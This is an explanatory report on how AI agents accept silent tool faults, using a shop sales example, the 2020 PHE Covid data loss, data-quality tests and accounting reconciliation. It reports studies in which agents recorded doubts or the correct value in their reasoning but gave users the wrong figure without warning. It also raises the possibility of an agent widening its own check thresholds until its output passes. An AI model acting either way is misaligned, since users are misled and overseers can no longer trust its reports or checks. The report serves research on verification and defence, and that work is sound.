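# Human professional verification practices as models for checking the tool outputs of AI agents

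## How agents come to accept wrong tool outputs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. To call a tool, the model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and some arguments, such as a search query or a range of dates. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. That result, the tool output, may be a page of search results, rows from a database, the answer to a calculation or another agent's report. The agent usually has no other access to the data or systems behind the tool, so it doesn't have any information that the output leaves out.

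Some tool failures come with an error message. According to the *Errors* page of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, a tool sets `isError` to true to report a failure that the model should see. A silent fault is a tool failure that raises no error, so a wrong or incomplete output looks normal. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, define it by three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the information is incomplete or otherwise inadequate for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or the user. In their example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then reports on "the records". They examined 15 scientific data tools and confirmed 91 such failures by hand. Most arose in the tool's programming interface (52) or in the code that wraps it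 for the agent (25), before the agent had read anything. They chose tools with suspected problems, so the failures illustrate what can go wrong but provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

Accountants, journalists, banks and hospitals faced this problem long before language models existed, because they too act on records that somebody else produced. Data engineers run data-quality tests, which automatically compare incoming data with stated expectations such as a row count or a range. Accountants practise reconciliation, in which they compare two separately kept records of the same events and explain every difference. Fact-checkers use lateral reading, which means judging a source by what other sources say about it. News agencies have written rules for how their staff check claims. Banks require four-eyes review, in which a second person must approve an action before it takes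 effect. Hospitals have a second member of staff repeat certain checks, sometimes from the original evidence and without seeing the first result. Auditors have a duty to be sceptical of the accounts that a company shows them. Researchers have begun to give agents versions of these routines, including a second agent that monitors the first one's answers.

### A month of sales with thirty orders missing

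Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for total sales in March. The agent requests all March orders from a payments tool. The tool sends 100 orders per page, so it returns the first 100 with a success message. The agent adds them up and reports $41,200. The shop actually had 130 orders in March, worth $52,900.

Every order and amount in that output is correct, and the agent added the amounts correctly. Its mistake was treating these orders as March's orders, and the output contains no false statement that a more careful reader could have caught.

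There is evidence of the error elsewhere, but an agent has to look for it. The shop's bank received $51,313 for March, which is the true total of $52,900 less a 3% fee. Sales of $41,200 would have produced a deposit of $39,964. The three earlier months had 118, 124 and 127 orders, so exactly 100 in March would be a sharp drop as well as a suspiciously round number.

Page limits like the one in the example are common. Square, a payments company, lists at most 100 payments per page, and its interface returns 100 even when asked for more. An incomplete result includes a cursor, a short code that the caller sends back to get the next page. In Square's illustration, a search that matches 500 customers returns 100 of them plus a cursor, and the last page has no cursor. A programmer who has read the documentation knows what the cursor means, but an agent may not.

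Other tools give agents even less information for judging their output. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. A search for the year 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" because it could fetch at most 20. Jeffries then gave three models the same search results under two wordings. With wording like the original, the models made false claims about the completeness of the results in 62% of answers. They made none when the output stated how many more documents matched and warned that the list was not exhaustive.

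Data can also go missing between the tool and the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a deployed system in which the connecting software cut off long results, affecting 3,827 of 11,189. Within the cut results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%. Error logs are a poor guide to such problems. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email tasks, the model Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 tool calls with four observed failures, a success rate of 99.7%, but completed a much smaller share of its tasks.

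### Correct answers that give way to wrong outputs

It is hard to blame the agent for the March figure if it had no reason to doubt the output. A harder test is whether an agent passes on a wrong output when it could have answered correctly without the tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* on 14 models from six families, including Qwen, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. They let each tool run normally, changed only the part of its output relevant to the answer, and checked whether the change appeared in the agent's answer to the user.

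The experiments used three tools. For web search, agents answered 418 factual questions, and an editing model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. In the plausible version, the wrong answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one. For example, results about the German chancellor named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. A cruder version used the answer to an unrelated question, so the results gave the chancellor as "11". Another used a made-up answer, "Teslan Fengrave".

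In the sub-agent task, the agent had to summarise three named documents from a collection of 45 papers and novels. It could send each one to a second language model, which replied with a five-sentence summary and no source text. The researchers replaced one main claim in the summary. In the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, the Transformer used convolution instead of attention.

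For the code executor, agents worked through 300 arithmetic problems. The tool ran the agent's code correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in the result by a fixed factor, between 1.01 and 2 in the milder version. It also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The study's two measures answer different questions. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent's final answer uses the planted content, out of all cases in which that content reached the agent. A high adoption rate is ambiguous, since people give agents tools precisely to supply what the model lacks. The override rate therefore counts adoption only on items that the same model answers correctly without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. For the plausible search results, the replaced claims and the milder arithmetic errors, the means over the 14 models were:

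| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Deferring to fresh search results is often sensible, because a model's memory of who is chancellor, for example, may be out of date. But the override rate for search stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

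Agents can accept wrong tool outputs even on arithmetic problems they can solve unaided. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the problems right without the tool, yet it gave the tool's corrupted number on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. Muse-Glimmer-30B did so on only 4.7%, but it adopted 67.7% of the plausible search errors. None of the 14 models resisted errors from all three tools.

The errors that agents accept follow a fairly regular pattern. Agents adopted 56.3% of the milder arithmetic errors when the sign stayed the same and 14.7% when it flipped. They adopted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms. In search, they adopted 12.6% of values taken from unrelated questions and 36.9% of invented names and extreme invented numbers. They were thus much more likely to accept a made-up name of the right type than a real value of the wrong type. Agents seem to check roughly whether an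 output is the kind of thing that could be an answer, and a sales total of $41,200 would pass that check even if it were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models they class as frontier on a subset of 90 search questions. Adoption was 52.0% for GPT-5.4, 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9% for Grok 4.6, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The sample is small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%), so the ranking among the four is unreliable. The four did better as a group than most of the 14 but still adopted about half of the planted answers.

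Agents also accepted wrong outputs in more realistic tasks. In one task, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's reading report. They scored 99.2% when the report was accurate. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in it, adoption reached 94.7% and the override rate 91.9%. The override rate is somewhat inflated because, with four options per question, some of the answers counted as correct without the tool must have been lucky guesses. In another task, agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Accuracy fell from over 98% to 26.2% when the sub-agent and the code executor both returned wrong results, and to 19.8% when search and the code executor did.

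One comparison suggests that agents are more likely to accept a wrong result when it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted wrong arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same kind of wrong number. The setups differed in more than wording, and the prompt for the tool version told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so some of the gap may come from the models following that instruction. For search results and summaries, the presentation made little difference, except that adoption rose when the search results appeared under a "Context" heading.

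### Doubts that never reach the user

An obvious explanation is that agents fail to notice the error. In many runs that explanation is wrong.

Agents often made more tool calls when the outputs were corrupted, which is consistent with their having noticed a problem. Their reasoning text is more direct evidence. Qwen3-30B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, adopted a mildly corrupted executor result in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259, but the model warned the user in none of them. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of such runs and warned the user in 6.9%.

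The label "conflict" also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, so its counts overstate how often the model doubted the number itself. The GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning, and how often those summaries showed signs of doubt varied widely (4.1% for GPT-5.4-mini on arithmetic, for example). But the mentions of the correct value are hard to dismiss. In about three quarters of those 355 runs, Qwen3-30B-Think wrote down the correct value yet gave the user the wrong one.

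Across all the search and code runs in which an agent adopted planted content, only 4.2% of final answers included a warning that something might be wrong with that content. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without that model the rate is 1.5%.

The researchers then applied linear probes to three of the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's numerical state, in this case just after the first tool output had arrived. They used only arithmetic runs in which the agent went on to accept the output, and tested whether the probes could distinguish correct outputs from corrupted ones. The probes' AUROC scores were 0.997, 0.993 and 1.000, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

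So the network's internal state differed between right and wrong results even when the answer didn't reflect the difference. But a probe can pick up information that plays no part in what the model does next, so this doesn't show that the model believed the result was wrong and suppressed that belief. Yang and colleagues tested whether the internal state affects the answer by pushing it further in the "corrupted" direction while the model wrote. At a mild setting, Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong outputs fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy rose from 23% to 29%. At the strongest setting, adoption fell almost to zero, but accuracy with correct tool outputs dropped from 100% to 10%. In the other two models, mild pushes reduced adoption a little without a comparable gain in accuracy.

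### What instructions and training changed

If an agent has doubts and doesn't act on them, perhaps someone only needs to tell it to. Yang and colleagues wrote three such instructions and tried each on six models. "Compare" told the agent to set the central claim in the tool output against what it already knew and base its answer on the comparison. "Verify" applied when an output conflicted with prior knowledge or with the task, and required one follow-up check of a different kind, in search of evidence against the output. "Disclose" told the agent to state competing claims in its answer and say which one it used and why. Mean adoption rates were:

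| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The gains are real but modest. For search, they are smaller than the table's figures because the instructions also changed how often agents encountered the planted answer. On questions where agents encountered it both with and without the instruction, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0.

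"Compare" also makes agents sometimes reject correct outputs, because they rely more on their own memory. Mean accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and for Qwen3-30B it fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. "Verify" barely changed accuracy, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as the better starting point. Its effect varied widely between models. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong arithmetic from 60.4% to 31.3% but did nothing for Gemma-4-31B.

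These figures may understate what verification could do, because the follow-up check went through the same corrupted tool. A new search query returned results edited to support the same wrong answer, a repeated request to the sub-agent returned the same text, and the executor applied the same factor to every number it printed for that problem. The agent could find an inconsistency this way, but it could hardly find an uncorrupted source. Similarly, in the March case, an agent that repeats its request to the payments tool will get the same 100 orders again. The bank deposit is useful because it reached the shop by another route.

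Further training helped less than the instructions did. The researchers trained three open models on search tasks by four standard methods, including training on examples of successful resistance to a wrong output and on pairs of answers in which the preferred one resisted. Training on pairs, known as DPO, was the only method that lowered adoption of wrong outputs in all three models. Its best result was a drop from 83.1% to 78.4%, with a loss of 1.7 points in accuracy on correct outputs. Training on examples of resistance raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption from 68.8% to about 80%. The training runs used only 258 example trajectories and 327 preference pairs, so they are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve with far more data.

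### Error messages and plausible values

Tests that plant errors in single questions don't show how an agent responds to one bad output while carrying out a longer plan. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials over 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. Each faulty trial contained one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, through a timeout, a tool that had disappeared or a rejected parameter name. In other trials, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value: a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, a list with an item missing, or a replaced field.

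Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the call succeeded and the output was correct. Some of the agents that reacted to a corrupted value would therefore have reacted to a correct one too. The corruption itself added 32 points, and an explicit error added about twice as much. Rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of one another, although the errors call for quite different repairs. This supports Kraishan's interpretation that agents respond more to the error message than to the content. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar contrast between partial data and refused access.

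Not every missed value should be counted as carelessness, because an agent that never receives contradicting evidence has no fair chance to notice the error. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to interpret such experiments, separates runs in which a later tool call exposes the true state from runs in which this happens too late or never.

Kraishan compared six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems less often (by 9.3 points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points) and recovered equally often. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found that turning on reasoning made both sizes of Qwen model less likely to adopt plausible errors in all three tools. Kraishan's measure of noticing may explain part of the difference. A second model judged noticing from what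 the agent wrote after the tool output, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The Qwen models often kept doubts in their reasoning and left them out of their answers, so this measure could easily underestimate how much a reasoning model notices. The finding is also clearest in one of the three families, which makes it weak evidence for a general rule about reasoning models.

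Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. After a corrupted output, the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. The difference is small because a value that the agent only reads affects what it reports but doesn't change the environment. In the March error, for example, the shop's orders and bank account are correct, and only the owner's understanding of the month is wrong.

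Kraishan also tried the simplest remedy, adding one line to the prompt that told the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of plausible wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. He tested the line on only one pair of Claude models.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) tested a different single sentence, which worked very well. On 1,024 test items, the tool always returned something unusable, and in 14.10% of responses the model either asserted a value that the output could not support or made up a reason for declining. The rate fell to 0.87% when the model had to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before its answer. Requiring one of two words gives the model less leeway than asking it to check, and it puts the result where a user or a program can see it. But the outputs in that test gave the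 agent grounds to write FAILED. An agent that holds 100 valid March orders and a success message would most likely write OK, unless it had been told to expect about 120.

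## The missing Covid cases of 2020 and the testing of incoming data

In autumn 2020, Public Health England (PHE), the agency that compiled England's Covid-19 test results, left nearly 16,000 positive tests out of its daily figures because some files had grown too large for one step of an automatic process. The shop lost its thirty orders in much the same way. The test results that did get through were correct.

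Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that overnight on Friday 2 October, staff identified a fault in the process that loads positive laboratory results into reporting dashboards. The figures for 25 September to 2 October had omitted 15,841 cases, of which 11,968 should have appeared in the last three days of that period. By 1am on 3 October, the agency had passed all outstanding cases to NHS Test and Trace, the national contact tracing service.

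Everyone who tested positive received the result as normal. But the same records were also used for contact tracing, in which staff ask infected people whom they have recently met and tell those contacts to isolate. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament the following Monday that tracers had reached 51% of the missing cases by 9am that day, after 6,500 extra hours of work over the weekend (*Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*).

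Accounts of how the cases went missing differ a little. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* quotes a follow-up statement in which the agency blamed files that exceeded a maximum size. In a minister's written answer to Parliament, *NHS: Computer Software*, Whately (2020) added that these were Excel files and that the oversized ones "were not uploaded". Neither source mentions a row limit.

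According to the BBC's *Excel*, a news report from that week, laboratories sent their results as plain text lists, and PHE's process copied them into templates in XLS, an Excel format dating from 1987. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) gives the format's limit as 65,536 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a template could hold only about 1,400 cases, according to the BBC, and the process left off the rest. The XLSX format, available since 2007, holds 16 times as many rows.

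On either account, this was a silent fault. Adam Leon Smith, a software testing specialist quoted by UKAuthority, said that Excel doesn't handle unexpected situations in a way that connected systems can recognise. Reading the design documents might not have revealed the fault either. When an MP asked Hancock to publish diagrams of the government's other data processes, he replied that a diagram wouldn't necessarily show a file size limit.

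### What the delay may have cost

Fetzer and Graeber, two economists, used the accident to estimate how much contact tracing matters. Public data record the day of each swab and the day the case was published. They compared old versions of the dashboard to work out how many cases had reached the tracers late in each of 315 local districts. The number varied widely between districts, apparently by chance.

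They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much an outcome changed in heavily affected districts with how much it changed in lightly affected ones over the same period. If infections rose by 50 per 100,000 people in the first group and by 30 in the second, they would attribute the extra 20 to the delay. National trends and permanent differences between districts cancel out.

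Their estimates ranged from 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and from 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. They advised against taking these figures at face value, because infections spread between districts and don't grow linearly. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), reports relative effects instead. Over six weeks, cases that tracers handled properly led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths than cases they initially missed.

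A later study, *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023), followed individual people and found much less harm. It compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. The median time from test to completed tracing was six days for the delayed cases and three for the others. The people most at risk from the delay were those whom the infected person's contacts later met. Among them, hospital admissions were almost equal between the two groups (3.4% and 3.2%), and deaths were too rare to show a difference. Infections were higher for the delayed cases only among people outside the household, at 7.9% against 5.9%.

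Several of these researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which replaced PHE, but their criticism of the earlier estimate is substantive. Fetzer and Graeber inferred who had been affected from districts and swab dates, while Findlater and colleagues had the list of affected cases. However, a study of named contacts can't count infections passed to strangers, and if some of those strangers infected people in the comparison group, the two groups would look more alike than they should. The delay is well established, but the estimate of 1,500 deaths remains uncertain.

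### Eight kinds of test for incoming data

Engineers try to catch such losses with data-quality tests that run whenever new data arrive. Companies had written these tests for decades, mostly by hand and separately for each system. In 2018 Sebastian Schelter and colleagues at Amazon described Deequ, a software library that made such checks easier to write and reuse. An engineer states rules that a table should satisfy, for example that no order number repeats, and Deequ calculates the statistics needed to test them and reports any rule that fails. It can also store the statistics from each run and compare a new batch with earlier ones.

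A year later Eric Breck and colleagues at Google described a similar system for data used to train machine-learning models. In their example, a programming change makes a request to another system fail, which fills one field with the error value −1. Because −1 is a valid whole number, the model keeps making predictions, but worse ones, and later versions are trained on the bad data. A test that checks for negative values in that field catches the fault on the first day.

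The tests in common use fall into eight kinds, shown here with rules that the shop might set for its table of orders:

| Kind of test | What it checks | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The expected columns exist and have the right types | The amount is a number |
| Completeness | Required fields contain a value | Every order has a date |
| Uniqueness | No record appears twice | No order number repeats |
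| Range | Values lie within stated limits | Amounts are between $1 and $5,000 |
| Freshness | The newest record is recent enough | The last order is less than two days old |
| Volume | The number of rows is plausible | A month has 105 to 141 orders |
| Distribution | Values follow their usual pattern | The average order is close to $410 |
| Agreement between tables | Records match those in another table | Every order belongs to a known customer |

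Current tools have many of these checks built in. dbt, a widely used program for preparing data inside a database, comes with tests for missing values, repeated values, values outside an approved list and references to records that don't exist. Each test is a query for rows that break the rule, and it passes if the query finds none. Great Expectations, another common tool, includes a rule for a table's row count. For many of its rules about individual values, the engineer can set a share of exceptions to allow.

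Engineers also have to decide what happens when a test fails. A warning records the failure and lets the data through. A block stops the next step until someone deals with the problem. Quarantine sets the suspect rows or the whole batch aside for inspection while other data continue. In dbt, the engineer marks each test as a warning or an error, and an error during a full build stops dbt from building the tables that depend on the table that failed the test.

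For the March orders, a volume test with two levels might look like this:

```
count = number of March orders received

BLOCK  if count is exactly 100          (the tool's page limit)
WARN   if count is under 105 or over 141   (more than 15% from the

earlier average of 123)
```

Quarantine is useful when the rows that arrived are bad, for instance when twelve orders have negative amounts. It would be the wrong response here because the 100 March orders that arrived are all good, and setting them aside wouldn't recover the thirty that are missing.

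### Which tests would have caught the two losses

Most of the eight tests would have missed the Covid loss. The cases that arrived had the right columns, the right types and reasonable values, and new ones arrived every day, so the data were fresh. A distribution test might have caught the loss because, as Findlater and colleagues note, the fault affected community testing sites but not hospitals. The share of cases from community sites should therefore have fallen, but someone would have had to think of tracking it.

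A volume test on the daily totals would probably have passed too, because the growth of the epidemic hid the loss. In the seven days before the discovery, according to Fetzer and Graeber, newly reported cases averaged 4,853 a day and stayed between 3,277 and 5,599, which looks like an ordinary week. PHE's count implies that about 4,000 cases a day were missing from the last three of those days, or at least two fifths of the cases that should have been reported on them. Once the backlog had cleared, the average was 11,814 a day.

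PHE could have tested the transfer reliably by counting the cases in the laboratories' lists, which were complete, and comparing that count with the number that reached its central system. This test needs no past data and no margin of error, since even one missing case is a failure. It would catch both files that were cut short and files that were never uploaded, while a rule that blocks any sheet with exactly 65,536 rows would catch only the first kind.

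The shop has the opposite pattern, since its volume test catches the missing orders and several other tests miss them. The 100 orders are genuine, so they pass the schema, completeness, uniqueness and range tests. They also pass the distribution test, because the average order is $412 among the first 100 and $407 among all 130. But 100 orders is 19% below the average of the three earlier months, which triggers the warning, and it equals the page limit, which triggers the block.

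Gaps in the dates are another clue. If the tool sends the oldest orders first and the shop sells at a steady rate, the hundredth order falls on about 24 March, and the last week is empty. If it sends the newest first, the first week is empty. A test that the orders cover the whole period requested would catch either gap and, like the page limit rule, needs no knowledge of earlier months.

As an immediate remedy, PHE split large files so that none reached the limit. An agent can do the same by requesting March's orders one week at a time. At about 29 orders a week, each request returns well under 100, and the results add up to 130.

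### Stating the expectation before the call

Engineers write their tests before the data arrive, and an agent could do the same before it calls a tool. If it needed the March orders, it would first write down that it expects probably 105 to 141 orders, all dated 1 to 31 March and each with an order number and an amount, and that the tool sends at most 100 at a time. It would also plan to get the next page if exactly 100 orders arrive, query the month by week if the total is still outside the range, and tell the owner the figure is incomplete if neither step resolves the problem.

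When the first 100 orders arrive, the agent has little left to decide. It fetches the next page, finds another 30 orders, checks that the dates run to the end of the month and reports $52,900.

The order of these steps matters because it is easy to invent a reason for accepting a plausible output. An agent that first sees 100 orders can suppose that March was quiet. If it has already written that it expects about 123, it has to explain the difference. These steps also demand more of agents than the prompt line that Kraishan tried without success, which didn't require them to state an expectation. They may therefore work better, but that would need to be tested in an experiment.

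An agent should compare a tool's output with what it expected as soon as the output arrives. Kaynar and colleagues found that partial data led to confident fabrication in up to 38% of runs, and that this happened when the agent accepted the faulty data at first, before retrying anything. If the agent made the comparison only when writing its final answer, it would be too late for the steps it had already taken.

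Ordinary software can make the comparison for the agent. It can easily count rows and compare two numbers, and its check doesn't depend on how plausible the result looks. In 2026 several research groups built such tests into the harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) presents SilentGuard, which checks every tool result and re-checks any failing result once. Its developers measured silent failures in 15 real programming interfaces. The faults they studied produced well-formed, internally consistent responses, so no check on the response alone could have exposed them. SilentGuard instead uses invariants, relationships that must hold if the data are right. In the sales example, the weekly counts for March must add up to the monthly count. Where no exact invariant exists,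 SilentGuard uses rules learned from earlier clean responses.

When a fault occurs, it usually leads to a statement that the count can't be determined. That is less useful to the shop owner than the right count, but much better than being confidently told $41,200. Repeating the call works better for faults that clear up within one or two calls, while a page limit requires a different request.

Some systems leave more of the decision to the agent. Panthi and Abdelfattah's *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that detects when a tool result breaks a contract, a written statement of what the tool should deliver. The software attaches a warning and offers the agent recovery tools, but doesn't restrict what the agent does next. It produced gains with models from three providers and in two test environments, mainly where the fault prevented the agent from completing its task. The March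 error would not stop the agent from finishing, so these results give the least reason to expect gains in cases like it.

SilentGuard's developers found that agents state lower confidence when a result carries a warning, and that many mention the warning. This is an improvement on Yang and colleagues' experiments, where agents mostly left their doubts out of their answers, but the user still gets a number that may be wrong.

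*Fail Loudly* (2026) extends the tests from the data an agent receives to what the agent does with them. Its system, RADAR, is for agents that analyse data from many files. The agent must submit each operation in a fixed format, and the software checks the inputs, the results and the requirements for the final output against the evidence collected so far. If a check fails, the agent must revise its analysis. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that both the run-time checks and the preserved evidence raised task scores and reduced silent errors. They also audited an agent that repeatedly verified its own work and found that silent errors persisted, which supports running checks outside the model.

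### One-off calls, false alarms and plausible errors

Engineers who test the same feed every day can learn what is normal, but an agent often calls a tool once, for a question nobody has asked before. Even in a longer task, a fault may occur before the agent has much to compare it with. In Kraishan's trials, half of the corrupted values arrived by the second step, though the tasks' reference solutions had a median of seven tool calls.

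Some tests, such as those for the page limit and the dates covered, need no history. For others, the agent could request earlier months for comparison, but in the shop's case this could hide the error. Each of the three earlier months had more than 100 orders, so the same faulty request would return exactly 100 for each, and 100 in March would look normal. The agent might notice that four identical round numbers are odd, but a separate source, such as the shop's past monthly reports, would be safer. Similarly, if earlier outputs were incomplete, rules learned from them would accept incomplete data as normal.

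Setting the thresholds is harder. The example rule warns when the count is more than 15% from the average of 123, so 100 orders trigger it. With a tolerance of 20%, the lower limit would be just over 98, and 100 orders would not trigger the warning. A tolerance of 5% would flag the true March count of 130 as too high. With only three earlier months of data, there is no very good way to choose between these settings, and a shop with strong seasonal sales would need different limits for December and January.

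False alarms also add up across tests. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, runs five tests on each output, and each test has a 1% chance of failing on good data. If the tests are independent, about 63% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. A person who receives that many soon stops reading them. An agent may read every alarm, but it can waste calls investigating false ones or reject correct data, as some agents did in Yang and colleagues' experiments when told to compare search results with their own knowledge.

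Breck and colleagues at Google found that standard tests for a change in distribution were too sensitive for data sets as large as theirs, because even a trivial difference between two days counted as statistically significant. They instead measured the largest change in any single value's share of the data. An engineer can set a limit on that change directly, for example by asking for an alert when card payments fall from 60% of orders to below 50%.

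False alarms matter less if the agent takes disruptive action only when a reliable test fails. Requesting another page takes almost no time, so the agent can do it every time it receives exactly 100 orders, including in the rare month that really had 100. Refusing to give the owner any figure is more disruptive, so the agent should do it only when the data fails a test that good data can't fail, such as whether the weekly counts add up to the monthly one. If a count is merely unusual, the agent should check it again and perhaps mention it in the answer.

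Thresholds also need revision as the business changes. In Google's system, an engineer who sees an alert either fixes the data or updates the rule. An agent that could update its own rules during a task might widen the range until its output passed. The person who set the thresholds, or software that the agent can't alter, should therefore keep control of them.

These checks don't catch a wrong value that looks normal. If the payments tool had dropped five orders instead of thirty, the agent would have received 125, which is close to the average and well inside the range. Kraishan's corruptions included lists with a single item missing, which a volume test wouldn't flag if the list was still of ordinary length. The Covid loss was far larger, but the daily totals still stayed within their recent range. Tighter thresholds wouldn't solve this, because any range that allows for ordinary variation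 also lets through errors of the same size.

The newer systems have the same limit. SilentGuard can't detect a fault that passes all of its checks, and *Outcome Monitors* describes detecting faults that its contracts can't express as an open problem. The shop could find five missing orders only by comparing the payments tool's total with a record that someone else keeps, such as the bank's. At the average order value, the tool's total would be about $2,000 too low, while the bank deposit would still match the value of all 130 orders minus the 3% fee.

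## Double entry, reconciliation and a benchmark of AI bookkeeping

Accountants compare a business's books with the bank's record every month. This comparison builds on an older routine, double-entry bookkeeping, which checks the books against themselves. An agent that keeps books has to pass both checks, but it can easily pass the double-entry check when the books are wrong.

In double entry, a bookkeeper records each event at least twice, in different accounts. An account is a running record of one thing, such as cash, stock or money owed to suppliers. Entries on the left side of an account are debits, and those on the right are credits. Debits increase assets (what the business owns) and expenses. Credits increase liabilities (what it owes), equity (the owner's stake) and income. For every event, total debits must equal total credits.

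The shop's first week might look like this:

| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner puts in $10,000 | Cash $10,000 | Equity $10,000 |
| The shop buys $3,000 of stock on credit | Stock $3,000 | Owed to suppliers $3,000 |
| It sells goods for $500 in cash | Cash $500 | Sales $500 |
| Those goods had cost $200 | Cost of goods $200 | Stock $200 |

The shop now has $10,500 in cash and $2,800 of stock, which makes $13,300 in assets. It owes $3,000, and the owner's stake, or equity, is the original $10,000 plus a profit of $300. Assets therefore equal liabilities plus equity, and they stay equal as long as every event has matching debits and credits. A balance sheet lists these amounts as of a given date.

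The rule exposes errors that affect only one side. If the bookkeeper debits cash with $500 but credits sales with $50, total debits come to $13,500 and total credits to $13,050. Accountants look for such differences with a trial balance, which lists every account's balance and totals the debits and credits. AQA's *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, a syllabus from an English exam board, lists the errors a trial balance can reveal: mistakes in addition, entries with one side missing, swapped digits and unequal amounts.

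Other errors leave the two totals equal:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody records a $500 cash sale | Cash and sales are $500 too low |
| Wrong account | A $500 repair goes into the equipment account | Assets and profit are $500 too high |
| Wrong original amount | Both sides of a $500 sale read $5,000 | Cash and sales are $4,500 too high |
| Full reversal | The bookkeeper debits sales and credits cash | Cash and sales are $1,000 too low |
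| Compensating errors | Rent and sales are each $90 too high | The errors cancel in the totals |

Accounting software has made the first group of errors rare. Examiners at ACCA, an international accountancy body, note in the student guide *Suspense accounts and error correction* that a computerised system will usually refuse an entry whose debits and credits don't match. Most errors in modern books are therefore ones that balancing can't reveal.

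The March error is one of them. An agent that entered the wrong figure in the shop's books would debit $39,964 to the bank account and $1,236 to card fees, and credit $41,200 to sales. The entry would balance to the cent even though it leaves out thirty orders.

### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

Recent models rarely get the amounts wrong, but they often choose the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations. For each transaction, the models had to reconstruct the journal entry, the set of debits and credits the organisation had recorded. In the models' best attempts out of three, 97.8% of the amounts were right, but the account that carried the main accounting decision was right in only 56.3% of cases.

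Choosing the right account is difficult because the median task offered 569 accounts, and the transaction alone often doesn't show which one is correct. When coins arrive in a company's wallet, the same amount could have come from a customer, another of the company's wallets, or a sister company that must now be repaid. The benchmark used the organisations' own entries as the answer key. Another accountant might dispute some of those entries, so a few of the accounts marked wrong may be defensible.

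Khattab and colleagues also tested their scoring by replacing every amount in the correct entries with 999.99. The altered entries still balanced, and they scored 0.85 or 0.90 out of 1 on 113 of the 118 tasks.

### Reconciling the March sales

To reconcile the shop's own record of its money with the bank's statement, an accountant works through these steps:

1. Take both records for the same dates.
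2. Tick off every item that appears in both.
3. List the items left over on either side.
4. Find the cause of each one.
5. Correct the books, ask the bank to correct its own mistake, or carry the item forward to next month.
6. Check that the two totals agree once these items are included.

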